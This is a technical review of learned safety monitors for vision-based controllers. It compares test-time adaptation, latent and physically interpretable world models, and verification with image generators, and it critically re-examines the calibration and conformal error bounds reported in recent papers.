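| Entropy of the average | 0.611 | 0.588 |
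| Unaltered forecast | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The label changes from "unsafe" to "safe". In this simplified version, the step moves every answer towards the side the average already favours. The label can therefore change only if the answer for the unaltered image disagrees with the average. When they agree, adaptation only makes the answer more confident. A real evaluator has many weights, so the effect on the unaltered image is harder to predict.

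### Low entropy means agreement

If the forecast in the example shows the car on the asphalt, adaptation has removed a false alarm, but if it shows the car on the grass, adaptation has turned a correct warning into a missed violation. The calculation is the same in both cases because it never uses the true label. Averages of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same entropy, and the method strengthens whichever answer has the higher probability.

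Experiments on image classification confirm this. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026), entropy minimization lowered the entropy of correct predictions by 0.50 on average and that of incorrect ones by 0.44, so wrong answers gained almost as much confidence as right ones. For 20.9% of the images, the altered copies led to a different prediction than the original image did.

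The final entropy is also a poor indicator of accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with nearly equal entropies, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

Adaptation is most likely to help if the evaluator already judges most copies correctly and misjudges the rest because of a distortion. It is likely to do harm if the distortion has removed the difference between safe and unsafe scenes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes this failure in medical imaging, where a shift in the data can merge separate classes before adaptation starts, and entropy minimization then reinforces the wrong grouping. A forecast so blurred that grass and asphalt look alike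 would cause the same failure.

A worse failure can occur if the changes build up from image to image. When Zhang and colleagues let their classifier keep adapting in preliminary tests, it tended to give every image the same label with full confidence. That output has zero entropy, and in a safety monitor the label could be "safe". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists a safeguard that rewards confidence on each image but variety across a batch. This suits a monitor badly because a well-driven car can produce hundreds of safe images in a row, so rewarding variety would encourage false alarms. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem more simply by restarting from the original weights for every image.

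### Results on normal, shifted and mixed images

Mao and colleagues compared an ordinary image evaluator, a latent evaluator and an image evaluator with MEMO on three kinds of test data. The normal images are undistorted. The shifted set has 500 forecasts with strong distortion, which people labeled by hand. The mixed set has 500 forecasts, some with such distortion and some without, in proportions that differ between systems. The table gives F1, then the missed-violation rate, in percent.

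| System | Evaluator | Normal | Shifted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Image | 99.56 / 0.42 | 63.94 / 52.78 | 78.23 / 23.53 |
| | Latent | 98.79 / 2.15 | 65.73 / 30.82 | 80.27 / 19.62 |
| | Image with MEMO | 97.13 / 0.62 | 81.65 / 7.07 | 91.34 / 4.37 |
| Cart pole | Image | 99.66 / 0.53 | 67.21 / 21.51 | 91.05 / 9.88 |
| | Latent | 99.67 / 0.61 | 69.14 / 18.34 | 89.33 / 7.69 |
| | Image with MEMO | 99.06 / 1.34 | 76.52 / 16.72 | 96.62 / 10.03 |
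| Donkey Car | Image | 96.20 / 2.69 | 93.03 / 18.25 | 94.43 / 6.05 |
| | Latent | 97.19 / 3.05 | 92.21 / 11.97 | 94.70 / 5.32 |
| | Image with MEMO | 96.05 / 3.21 | 94.14 / 9.15 | 95.97 / 5.42 |

MEMO's gain is by far the largest on the racing car. On shifted images, it raises the image evaluator's F1 from 63.94% to 81.65% and cuts missed violations from 52.78% to 7.07%. If half of the 500 images are unsafe, that is about 18 missed violations instead of 132, far too large a difference to be chance. Under the same assumption, the false alarm rate would be 26% with MEMO and 28% without it, so the gain doesn't come simply from labeling more images unsafe.

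The other gains are smaller. For the cart pole, F1 on shifted images rises by nine points, but the rate of missed violations falls only from 21.51% to 16.72%. With 250 unsafe images, that is a difference of about 12 images, which could be chance. For the Donkey Car, the rate halves from 18.25% to 9.15%, but F1 rises by only one point because the ordinary evaluator already reaches 93%. The ordinary evaluator's 93% F1 and 18.25% rate of missed violations are compatible only if at most about 225 of the 500 images were unsafe, so the drop in missed violations is at most about 20 images.

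On the mixed images of both systems, the latent evaluator misses a smaller share of violations than MEMO. On the cart pole, MEMO misses 10.03%, slightly more than the ordinary image evaluator, while the latent evaluator misses 7.69%. On the Donkey Car, the latent evaluator's rate is only 0.1 percentage points lower than MEMO's, a difference of less than one image.

On normal images, the adapted evaluator has the lowest F1 of the three for every system. This loss matters for the racing car, although the article describes it as almost nothing. If half of the normal images are safe, the scores imply that the car's false alarm rate rises from about 0.5% to 5%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found a similar pattern for Tent, an earlier entropy-based method. Tent helped most with severely corrupted photographs and did slight harm on a few mild corruptions where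 the classifier was already accurate.

This suggests adapting only when a forecast looks distorted. The introduction of the 2025 article describes a module that detects shifts and adapts selectively, but the article's algorithm has no detection step. Zhang and colleagues propose skipping adaptation when a well-calibrated classifier is already confident. That rule would be risky for distorted forecasts, because the evaluator may be confident but wrong.

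### What the gradient step adds

The 2025 tables don't show how much of the improvement comes from adaptation. Averaging the answers over altered copies of an image can correct some errors without changing any weights. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 22.5% for the plain classifier, 19.9% with averaging alone and 19.6% with MEMO. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, the errors were 63.9%, 61.3% and 58.8%, but there MEMO also updated the network's normalization statistics, and that update alone gave 61.1%.

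A fair test on the forecasts would therefore include averaging alone and an evaluator trained on distorted images, as in 2024. That training happens in advance, while MEMO has to process every copy of an image at run time. When Zhang and colleagues used MEMO with a large image classifier, it took about 0.97 seconds per image for 64 copies and 0.10 seconds for four. The racing and cart pole evaluators are much smaller and should be faster, but a monitor that checks several horizons would have to process a new set of copies for each forecast.

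### Whether latent evaluators are better

The 2025 article concludes that latent evaluators have higher F1 scores and miss fewer violations than image-based ones, which reverses the 2024 finding that latent evaluators did very poorly.

The table supports part of this conclusion. The latent evaluator misses fewer violations than the ordinary image evaluator on the shifted and mixed images of all three systems, but more on the normal images of all three. Its F1 is higher in six of the nine comparisons and lower on normal racing images, mixed cart pole images and shifted Donkey Car images. Most of the F1 differences are two points or less. On shifted racing images, missed violations fall from 52.78% with the ordinary evaluator to 30.82% with the latent one. The scores imply that false alarms rise from 28% to 36%, assuming half of the images are unsafe, so part of the advantage there comes from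 labelling more images unsafe.

Mao and colleagues attribute the latent evaluator's success to the autoencoder, whose KL term keeps the latent vectors smoothly arranged. The KL term cannot explain the reversal, because the 2024 autoencoder had the same term with the same weight. A change in the evaluator or its training is a more likely cause. An LSTM that processes several forecast vectors can use the motion between them, and an error in one vector matters less when its neighbours are accurate.

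The comparison also leaves out an adapted latent evaluator, because MEMO alters images. Mao and colleagues suggest adapting in the latent space as future work. This would require changes to 32 numbers that don't affect whether the scene is safe. Checking that is harder than checking whether a car in a blurred image is still on the grass.

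## Recovering physical quantities from images

The 32 numbers in an ordinary latent vector have no units, so nobody can tell from them whether a pole leans by 5 degrees or by 7. If one of the numbers were the pole's angle, the evaluator would only have to compare it with the 6-degree limit. That comparison needs no training, and a person could check it.

Researchers have extracted physical quantities from images with ready-made models and by training models on rough labels. A third method generates the image from the physical state, which lets engineers analyse the system before it runs.

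### A cart-pole forecast in degrees

Suppose a monitor estimates the pole's angle as 3.6 degrees in one image and 4.0 degrees in the next, 0.02 seconds later. The pole is then tipping at 20 degrees per second, and at that speed it would reach 6 degrees in five more steps.

The speed won't stay constant, because the controller pushes the cart at every step. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2026), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, use equations that include the push $F$. For an angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$,

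$$a = \frac{F + m_p l\,\omega^2 \sin\theta}{m_p + m_c}, \qquad \dot\omega = \frac{g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta}{l\left(\frac43 - \frac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_p+m_c}\right)},$$

where $m_p$ and $m_c$ are the masses of pole and cart, $l$ is the distance from the pivot to the pole's middle and $g$ is gravity. Each step of length $\tau$ adds $\tau\omega$ to the angle and $\tau\dot\omega$ to the speed. With a 1 kg cart, a 0.1 kg pole, $l = 0.5$ m and a push of 10 newtons, the forecasts in degrees are:

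| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Cart pushed towards the lean | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Cart pushed away from the lean | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

If the controller pushes the wrong way, the pole passes the limit at the third step. A forecast that jumped from 4 degrees to 15 in one step would be obviously impossible, but the same mistake would be hard to notice in an ordinary latent vector.

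The accuracy of the two starting angles limits the accuracy of the forecast. If each angle may be off by 0.2 degrees, the speed calculated from them may be off by 20 degrees per second, which is as large as the speed itself. A constant-speed forecast five steps ahead could then be off by 2.2 degrees. Estimating the speed from more than two images would reduce this error.

A single forecast also gives a label instead of a probability of safety. To estimate that probability, a monitor could run the equations from many plausible angles and speeds and calculate the fraction of runs in which the pole stays within 6 degrees.

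### Segmented objects and a language model

The first of the methods needs no training on the system at all. Mao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Safety Prediction for Autonomous Robots with Foundation World Models*, combined two kinds of foundation model, meaning large networks that others had already trained on broad data. It forecasts one step as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model, which divides a picture into objects, marks the pixels of the cart, the pole and the background in each of the last one to eight images.
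2. A short program computes each object's centroid, the average position of its pixels, and drops objects that have not moved.
3. A language model, either GPT 3.5 or Gemma 7B, receives the centroids and commands as text and returns a list of predicted positions for the next step.
4. The program moves each object's pixels to the predicted position. The controller takes this new image and issues its next command, and the cycle repeats.

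The last step supplies the future commands, which solves a problem that the latent forecasters had. Someone still has to decide which objects matter and how to turn their positions into a safety test, such as by computing the pole's angle from the centroids of the pole and cart.

Calculating the pole's angle from the centroids of the pole and cart is sensitive to small errors. If the pole's centroid is 25 pixels above the cart's and 2 pixels to the right, the angle is 4.6 degrees. Moving the pole's centroid one more pixel to the right changes the angle to 6.8 degrees.

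Mao and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 sequences each from the cart pole and a simulated lunar lander. Their cart pole counted as safe up to 45 degrees, a much looser limit than 6 degrees, but it had to stay safe at every step up to the horizon. They compared the language models with a standard world model and with two small networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM. Both networks used the same segmented objects but learned the motion from 30,000 extra sequences. The table gives results for predictions 30 steps ahead, given eight input images and a pole that starts upright.

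| Forecaster | Mean angle error | F1 | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard world model | 25.0° | 97.7% | 100% |
| Segments and trained MLP | 18.8° | 99.7% | 14% |
| Segments and trained LSTM | 31.1° | 93.2% | 8% |
| Segments and GPT 3.5 | 16.6° | 96.5% | 100% |
| Segments and Gemma | 11.5° | 98.3% | 100% |

The two language models have the smallest angle errors but miss every violation. This is probably because most of these poles stay upright, so a forecaster that always predicts a nearly upright pole has a small average error and never predicts a fall. The F1 scores are still high because safe cases are so common.

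Even at 10 steps, the language models' average angle error for upright poles was between 4.9 and 6.3 degrees, depending on the model and the number of images. Errors this large would make the forecasts useless when the limit is 6 degrees.

The lander results look better for the language models but are hard to trust. With eight images, GPT 3.5 missed fewer than 1% of violations at every horizon from 10 to 60 steps, though its F1 fell as low as 33%. Both trained networks had an F1 of zero at every horizon, so they never correctly recognised a safe case. An error in how the test turned positions into safety labels seems a more likely cause than the one Mao and colleagues suggest, which is that these networks forecast overly smooth paths that skip the unsafe moments. Such paths would make the networks predict "safe" too often, which would not produce an F1 of zero. The trained LSTM's horizontal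 error was also within one unit on average, while the safe zone was four units wide.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT 3.5 and Gemma 7B were small or old models even in 2024, and current ones might forecast much better. Still, the trained MLP missed far fewer cart-pole violations when given the same segmented objects, so the segmentation was probably good enough and the problem was probably the language models' forecasts. The Florida group's next method replaced the language model with equations of motion.

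### Rough labels and known equations

The physically interpretable world model of Mao and colleagues learns to estimate the state from images, but without exact labels. Many machines have a sensor, such as GPS or radar, that gives a range of likely values. The training data therefore pair each image with 50 samples from such a range, as well as the command. In the loss, the predicted quantities $z_p$ are compared with the average of the samples $\xi^{(l)}$:

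$$L_{\text{interp}} = \Big\| z_p - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{l=1}^{50}\xi^{(l)} \Big\|^2.$$

In the experiments, Mao and colleagues created artificial ranges from the simulator's true values. They shifted each true value at random and drew samples from an interval around the shifted value. The interval's width was 0%, 5% or 10% of the quantity's full range. For an angle that runs from −24 to 24 degrees, a 10% interval is 4.8 degrees wide, and its centre may be up to 2.4 degrees from the true value.

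The paper describes this supervision as strictly weaker than training on noisy labels. In practice the difference is small, because the loss uses only the average of the samples, which is close to the true value plus a random error. If each label gets a new shift, as the description suggests, the errors also cancel out over many images. An encoder trained with a sensor that always reads 2 degrees too high would learn the same error, and the experiments do not cover that case.

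Mao and colleagues compared two places to put the physical quantities:

- **Intrinsic.** One encoder produces a vector with some physical entries and some free ones, which hold whatever else the decoder needs to redraw the image.
- **Extrinsic.** An ordinary autoencoder learns first and then stays fixed. A second network, a small Transformer, converts its latent vector into physical quantities.

Each design came in a continuous version and a codebook version. The free entries matter because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out, an image also depends on lighting, texture and occlusion, which are not part of the physical state.

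Forecasting needs the form of the equations of motion but not the numbers in them. For the cart pole, training adjusts the two masses, the pole's length and the strength of the push until the forecasts match the rough labels. Recordings of the motion reveal only the ratios between the push and the masses, because doubling all three leaves every term in the equations above unchanged. Mao and colleagues report that the model recovered the true parameters with low error, which suggests that something else, perhaps the starting values, fixed the overall scale. Forecasts depend only on the ratios, so not knowing the scale does not make them less accurate.

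The tests covered the cart pole, the lunar lander and the Donkey Car, with 60,000 recorded runs for each. The Donkey Car's physics were simulated in Unity, according to the appendix, although the article calls the car a real platform. The model approximated the car as a bicycle with a learnable wheelbase. The baselines included a plain LSTM, a plain Transformer and four earlier methods for learning motion, two of which also estimate physical parameters from video or constrain them.

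Over 30 steps, both extrinsic versions had lower state errors than all the baselines they were compared with, and the codebook version was the most accurate and stable. Among the intrinsic versions the continuous one did better, sometimes beating the best extrinsic model. The article shows these errors only as curves. It does give exact figures for a different test, in which the controller received rebuilt images instead of real ones:

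| Share of correct commands | Exact labels | 10% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, intrinsic continuous | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Cart pole, extrinsic with codebook | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| Lunar lander, intrinsic continuous | 93.0% | 87.1% |
| Lunar lander, extrinsic with codebook | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Mao and colleagues recommend the extrinsic codebook version, but the intrinsic continuous one scores higher here in every case, including on the Donkey Car. With rough labels given as 10% ranges, the lander's controller issues a wrong command for about one in seven rebuilt images. A long forecast depends on those commands, so the errors would feed back into it.

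None of these tests measured missed violations or calibration. In their 2025 article on safety chances, Mao and colleagues cite an early version of this method as a way to make forecasts more physically consistent, but they compare only predictors that use images or ordinary latent vectors. It is therefore still unknown whether physical latents produce a better safety monitor. The cart pole would be an easy place to test this.

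### From the state to the image

*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to generate the camera image from the physical state, rather than the reverse, so that verification software can track whole sets of states through the control loop.

For each system, Geng and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 pairs of exact states and camera images. They also needed the equations of motion and the controller, which they used in the loss:

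$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(\hat I_{ij} - I_{ij}\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\big\|^2.$$

The first term compares the drawn image $\hat I$ with the real one $I$, both $H$ by $W$ pixels, and gives more weight to dark pixels, which usually belong to the pole or car. The second compares the controller's commands for the two images, which penalizes small drawing errors that add little to the first term but change the command.

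Earlier work used a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which generates the image from the state and some random numbers. The verifier must account for every value of those numbers, which enlarges the set of possible images. In a later revision, Geng and colleagues report that removing the random numbers shrinks the computed sets of reachable states by a factor of 2 to 637 on the cart pole, a pendulum, a car on a hill and a braking car.

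The revision also contains the cart-pole result mentioned in the first section. When a set of starting states is too large to decide, the software splits it and tries again. Halving all four dimensions creates 16 smaller sets each time, and after 800 seconds this left 21.88% of the starting states undecided. Halving only the widest dimension left 17.94%. Geng and colleagues split along the dimension that most affects the controller's later commands, which left 8.18%. Their rule often splits the cart's speed, which doesn't appear in the current image or in the limit on the pole's angle but changes the images that follow. On a four-dimensional braking system, the same rule left 55.55% undecided, compared with 60.96% for the next best rule.

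These proofs cover the system with the drawn images, and extending them to the real camera makes them certify far less. An earlier version of the work used conformal prediction to bound how far the two systems diverge. For the cart pole, the 95% bound was 0.093, or 5.3 degrees if the angle is in radians. Since the pole had to end within 12 degrees, the proof had to show that it ended within 6.7. Recall, which here must mean the share of truly successful starting cells that the software certified, fell from 85% to 13%. Under the 6-degree limit used in the monitoring papers, less than one degree would have remained. The later revision drops this step and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

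In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also object that a network that draws one image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. They add inputs for these conditions, each with a known range, so that a proof covers the whole range. For a braking car with color images, they reached a verdict on more than 80% of 10,000 groups of starting states in 550 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed.

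Their results also weaken the case against random inputs, which make verification compute-intensive but did not prevent it on a grayscale version of the task. Using a cGAN from earlier work, they decided every group in 1,043 GPU-hours.

### Where physical quantities are out of reach

All three methods fail if the camera doesn't show the quantity that matters, as with the temperature of the wax or the contents of the opaque bottle. The two that use equations of motion also need those equations to describe the real machine fairly well. Mao and colleagues expect worse forecasts if the equations leave out tyre slip, air resistance or delays in the motors. The bicycle model assumes that the tyres don't slip, but a safety monitor is most needed when the car is sliding.

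Safety must also depend on quantities that someone can list. This is easy for the cart pole, whose safety depends on one angle. For the simulated racing car, the monitor needs the shape of the road ahead as well as the car's position and speed. None of the three methods was tested on the racing car. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one way to supply the missing scene for robots, which is to reconstruct it in 3D and adjust a simulator until it reproduces recorded movements. This requires much of the modelling work that an image-based controller was supposed to avoid.

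The third method also does not monitor a running system, because its proofs are about states and the monitor has only images. To use such a proof, a monitor would have to estimate the state, for instance with a physically interpretable encoder, and then look up the result for that state. In the earlier version of Geng and colleagues' work, each cart-pole cell covered 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees, so an error of one degree in the estimated angle would put the estimate about 17 cells off. Near the edge of the certified region, the monitor could not determine whether the proof applied.

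## Turning scores into probabilities with error bounds

A monitor's network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for "safe", but that number may not match how often the car stays on the track. Cross-entropy training pushes the output towards the true probability of safety, but only on the training data. Once the network labels nearly all of those examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising an output of 0.9 to 0.99, and the extra confidence often isn't justified on new images.

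Mao and colleagues found in 2024 that their networks' scores tended to be too high when above 0.5 and too low when below it. They first correct the scores with a calibrator, using held-out data, and then use conformal prediction to bound the remaining error.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well a monitor is calibrated. It groups cases with similar predictions and plots each group's average predicted chance of safety against the share of its cases that were safe. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie on the diagonal.

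Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If group $B_j$ has an average prediction $\bar g_j$ and a truly safe share $\bar\varphi_j$, and there are $n$ cases in total, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\bar\varphi_j - \bar g_j\big|.$$

The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared difference between each prediction $g_i$ and its label $\varphi_i$:

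$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-\varphi_i)^2.$$

Suppose a monitor predicts a 0.9 chance of safety for 60 cases, and 48 of them (80%) turn out safe. It predicts a 0.2 chance for another 40 cases, and 12 of them (30%) turn out safe. The predictions for both groups are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. A calibrator would change the two predictions to 0.8 and 0.3. A monitor with no information could report 0.6, the overall share of safe cases, for every case.

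| Monitor | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Calibrated: 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |

The monitor that always reports 0.6 has a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The Brier score separates it from the calibrated monitor because it also rewards telling safe cases from unsafe ones. When every case in a group gets the same prediction, the score splits into two parts:

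$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}(\bar g_j-\bar\varphi_j)^2 + \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bar\varphi_j(1-\bar\varphi_j).$$

Calibration removes the first part, which is only 0.01 in the example. The second part, 0.18, shrinks only if the monitor sorts the cases better.

This matters for the claim by Mao and colleagues that chances are easier to predict than labels over long horizons. Their evidence is that ECE stays low at horizons where F1 drops, but a monitor can keep a low ECE while losing most of its information. The longer version of the 2024 paper gives both scores for the direct LSTM on the racing car, trained on single controllers:

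| Horizon | ECE after calibration | Brier score after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 100 steps | 0.013 | 0.152 |
| 200 steps | 0.018 | 0.195 |

If half the test cases are safe, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The LSTM improves on that by 88% at 20 steps but by only 22% at 200. Its probabilities at 200 steps are well calibrated, which is useful, but they separate safe from unsafe cases much less well than at 20 steps. Calibration is therefore easier to achieve than correct labels, but it doesn't make the future easier to predict.

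### How the calibrators work

Temperature scaling, the simplest calibrator, divides both raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. For a network output $s$, the corrected chance $g$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = \frac1T\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, while 0.5 is unchanged. The user picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the calibration data. Only $T$ has to be fitted, so a small calibration set is enough. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the predictions or moves one across 0.5, so the labels, F1 and AUROC stay the same.

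Isotonic regression lets the correction take any shape that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score and averages neighbouring labels wherever they are out of order. If five cases have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, the second and third are out of order, so both become 0.5 and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. As here, the method can assign a probability of 0 or 1 based on only one or two cases, and it needs far more data than temperature scaling.

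Mao and colleagues tried five other calibrators. Logistic calibration is temperature scaling with an added shift, and beta calibration has one more adjustable number than logistic calibration. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of safe cases in its group. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) averages over many such groupings, and an ensemble of near-isotonic regressions (ENIR) averages several curves that may fall slightly as the score rises.

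For each system they kept whichever calibrator had the lowest ECE. On the racing car this was isotonic regression, and on the other two systems it was ENIR. They describe using a single calibration set for both fitting and choosing, which would favour flexible methods. The test results are a better guide, because isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it, where it gives each block of cases the share observed in that block.

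### Results before and after calibration

In their 2025 article, Mao and colleagues report a lower ECE after calibration for nearly every model, system and horizon. The table shows the longest horizons:

| ECE, before → after | Racing car, 180 steps | Cart pole, 30 steps | Donkey Car, 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct CNN | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.280 → 0.075 |
| Direct LSTM | 0.168 → 0.012 | 0.212 → 0.018 | 0.334 → 0.208 |
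| Forecasting LSTM | 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.526 → 0.012 | 0.243 → 0.032 |
| Forecasting VQ-Transformer | 0.052 → 0.0002 | 0.259 → 0.011 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

After calibration, the error for the simulated systems is at most about two percentage points. Calibration helped much less for the Donkey Car, where the direct LSTM's predicted probabilities are still off by 21 points on average, probably because all four data sets had to come from the limited supply of hand-labeled images.

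Some of these figures must be wrong. The square of the ECE can never exceed the Brier score on the same predictions, because averaging within groups can only cancel errors. The cart pole CNN's ECE of 0.739 before calibration would require a Brier score of at least 0.546, but the article gives 0.190. Several other pairs of ECE and Brier scores break the same rule, so part of the apparent improvement on the cart pole may come from a mistake in the "before" figures.

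A second problem is that the racing LSTM's Brier score at 60 steps, 0.002 after calibration, appears inconsistent with its other results. The model's F1 and missed-violation rate together imply that at least 13% of its labels are wrong, whatever the balance of safe and unsafe cases. With a threshold of 0.5, each wrong label adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, so the Brier score should be at least 0.03 unless calibration corrected nearly all the wrong labels.

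The racing ECE figures for the direct CNN, the direct LSTM and the forecasting LSTM also match those in the 2024 paper to four decimals, both before and after calibration, although the F1 scores for these models changed. The ECE figures may therefore describe the older models. In both papers, calibration brings direct predictors' scores closer to the observed frequencies, which is plausible, but the exact sizes of the improvements are less trustworthy.

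### Correcting for the share of safe cases

Scores learned from balanced data need correcting before use, as mentioned earlier, and so do chances from a calibrator fitted on such data. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated on data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, and in use a share $\pi$ of cases is safe. By Bayes' rule, the correct chance is

$$g = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

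This formula assumes that safe cases look the same in both data sets, as do unsafe ones, and that only their proportions differ. When 90% of cases are safe, the scores change as follows:

| Score on balanced data | Chance when 90% of cases are safe |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 |

An operator who acts whenever the reported chance of safety falls below 0.5 would stop cars whose true chance is as high as 0.9. Logistic calibration can fix this by adding $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds, and isotonic regression can fix it if its calibration data have the natural mix of safe and unsafe cases. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged.

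It is unclear what mix of safe and unsafe examples Mao and colleagues used for calibration, because neither the 2024 paper nor the 2025 article mentions rebalancing the calibration or validation set. If the calibration data had been 90% safe and the test data half safe, the calibrated probabilities would have been far off on the test data, and the published ECE would be high. The published ECE is low, which suggests that the two sets had a similar mix.

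So either both sets had the natural mix of safe and unsafe cases, or half the cases in each set were safe. The first possibility fits the published F1 scores better, at least for the cart pole at 10 steps, where at least 92% of test cases must have been safe. If half the cases in each set were safe, the published probabilities would need the correction above before anyone could use them in real operation.

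### The conformal bound, step by step

Calibrated probabilities still contain errors, so Mao and colleagues use the validation set to compute a bound on how large those errors may be.

1. Sort the validation cases by predicted chance and divide them into 10 bins of equal size. For the racing car, each bin has 6,000 cases.
2. From one bin, draw $N$ cases at random, putting each back before the next draw. Repeat this to get $M$ resamples.
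3. For resample $i$, compute the average predicted chance $q_i$, the share of cases that were truly safe $p_i$, and the error $\delta_i = |q_i - p_i|$.
4. Rank the $M$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $n = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the bin's bound $c$.
5. At run time, find the bin that the predicted chance $g$ belongs to and report the interval from $g-c$ to $g+c$.

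They used $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 200$ for the racing car, $N = 100$ and $M = 100$ for the cart pole, and $\alpha = 0.05$ for both.

The method averages over many cases because a single outcome is always 0 or 1. If the prediction is 0.8, the error on one case is either 0.2 or 0.8, even when the true probability is 0.8.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If we draw one more resample from the same bin, its error is equally likely to take any of the $M+1$ positions in the ranking, since nothing distinguishes the new resample from the others. With $M = 99$, the method picks the 95th smallest error, and the new error is no larger than that with probability at least 95/100.

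The conference version of the 2024 paper has a different formula, $n = \lceil (M/2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With $M = 99$, it selects the 48th smallest error, which guarantees only 48% coverage. Dividing by two makes sense when half of the $M$ cases are used to train a model and only the other half provide errors to rank. Here all $M$ errors are ranked, so the formula in the longer version is correct.

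The experiments probably used the correct formula, because the measured coverage is close to the target. In the 2025 article, Mao and colleagues found that the bounds contained 96.24% of the errors on test data for the racing car, 96.09% for the cart pole and 98.52% for the Donkey Car. The standard deviations are between four and six percentage points, so some individual results were below 95%.

### How wide the intervals are

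The average bound depends on which publication one reads:

| Average bound | Racing car | Cart pole | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, proceedings | 0.022 | 0.0041 | – |
| 2024, longer version | 0.0924 | 0.0409 | – |
| 2025 article | 0.0924 | 0.0409 | 0.0628 |

The racing average of 0.0924 combines two groups of predictors with very different bounds. In the longer version, the bounds average about 0.016 over all horizons for direct predictors and about 0.245 for forecasting predictors. For forecasting predictors trained on single controllers, the bound grows from 0.03 at 20 steps to 0.22 at 60 and 0.41 at 200. An interval of 0.5 plus or minus 0.41 runs from 0.09 to 0.91, which gives an operator almost no information.

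The faulty formula alone doesn't explain the smaller averages in the proceedings. With 1,000 cases per resample, an error's random variation is at most about 0.016, so choosing a middle-ranked error would lower a bound of 0.41 by just a few hundredths. The racing average would still be at least 0.07. An average of 0.022 would make more sense if it covered mainly direct predictors. The cart pole figure of 0.0041 is almost exactly a tenth of 0.0409, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

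The wide bounds also cast doubt on the low ECE reported for the same forecasting predictors. At 200 steps, the bound of 0.41 means that predictions in a typical bin were wrong by nearly 0.4 on average, yet the reported ECE after calibration is 0.001. The Brier score of 0.43 supports the wide bound, since it is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. These predictors were therefore probably poorly calibrated at long horizons, even after calibration. The 2025 article repeats the 2024 ECE values for the forecasting LSTM on racing, so it isn't independent evidence of good calibration.

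The direct predictors' bounds are narrow because of the resample size, $N$, rather than high precision. Even if a bin is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, the safe share in a resample varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/N}$. The bound is then roughly 0.08 for $N = 100$, 0.025 for $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.008 for $N = 10{,}000$. Because users choose $N$, they can make the interval around a well-calibrated prediction almost as narrow as they like without learning anything new about the car.

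### What the guarantee covers

In the 2025 article, Mao and colleagues sought an interval that contains the true chance of safety for the images at hand. Their theorem covers only the average over another resample from the same bin, which is a much weaker guarantee.

Suppose every image in a bin gets a predicted chance of staying safe of 0.8. Half the images show a car in the middle of the track, with a true chance of 1.0, and half show a car drifting outwards, with a true chance of 0.6. The bin's average is exactly right, so the bound with $N = 1{,}000$ is about 0.025 and the interval runs from 0.775 to 0.825. This interval doesn't contain the true chance for any of the images. The theorem still holds because resample averages stay near 0.8.

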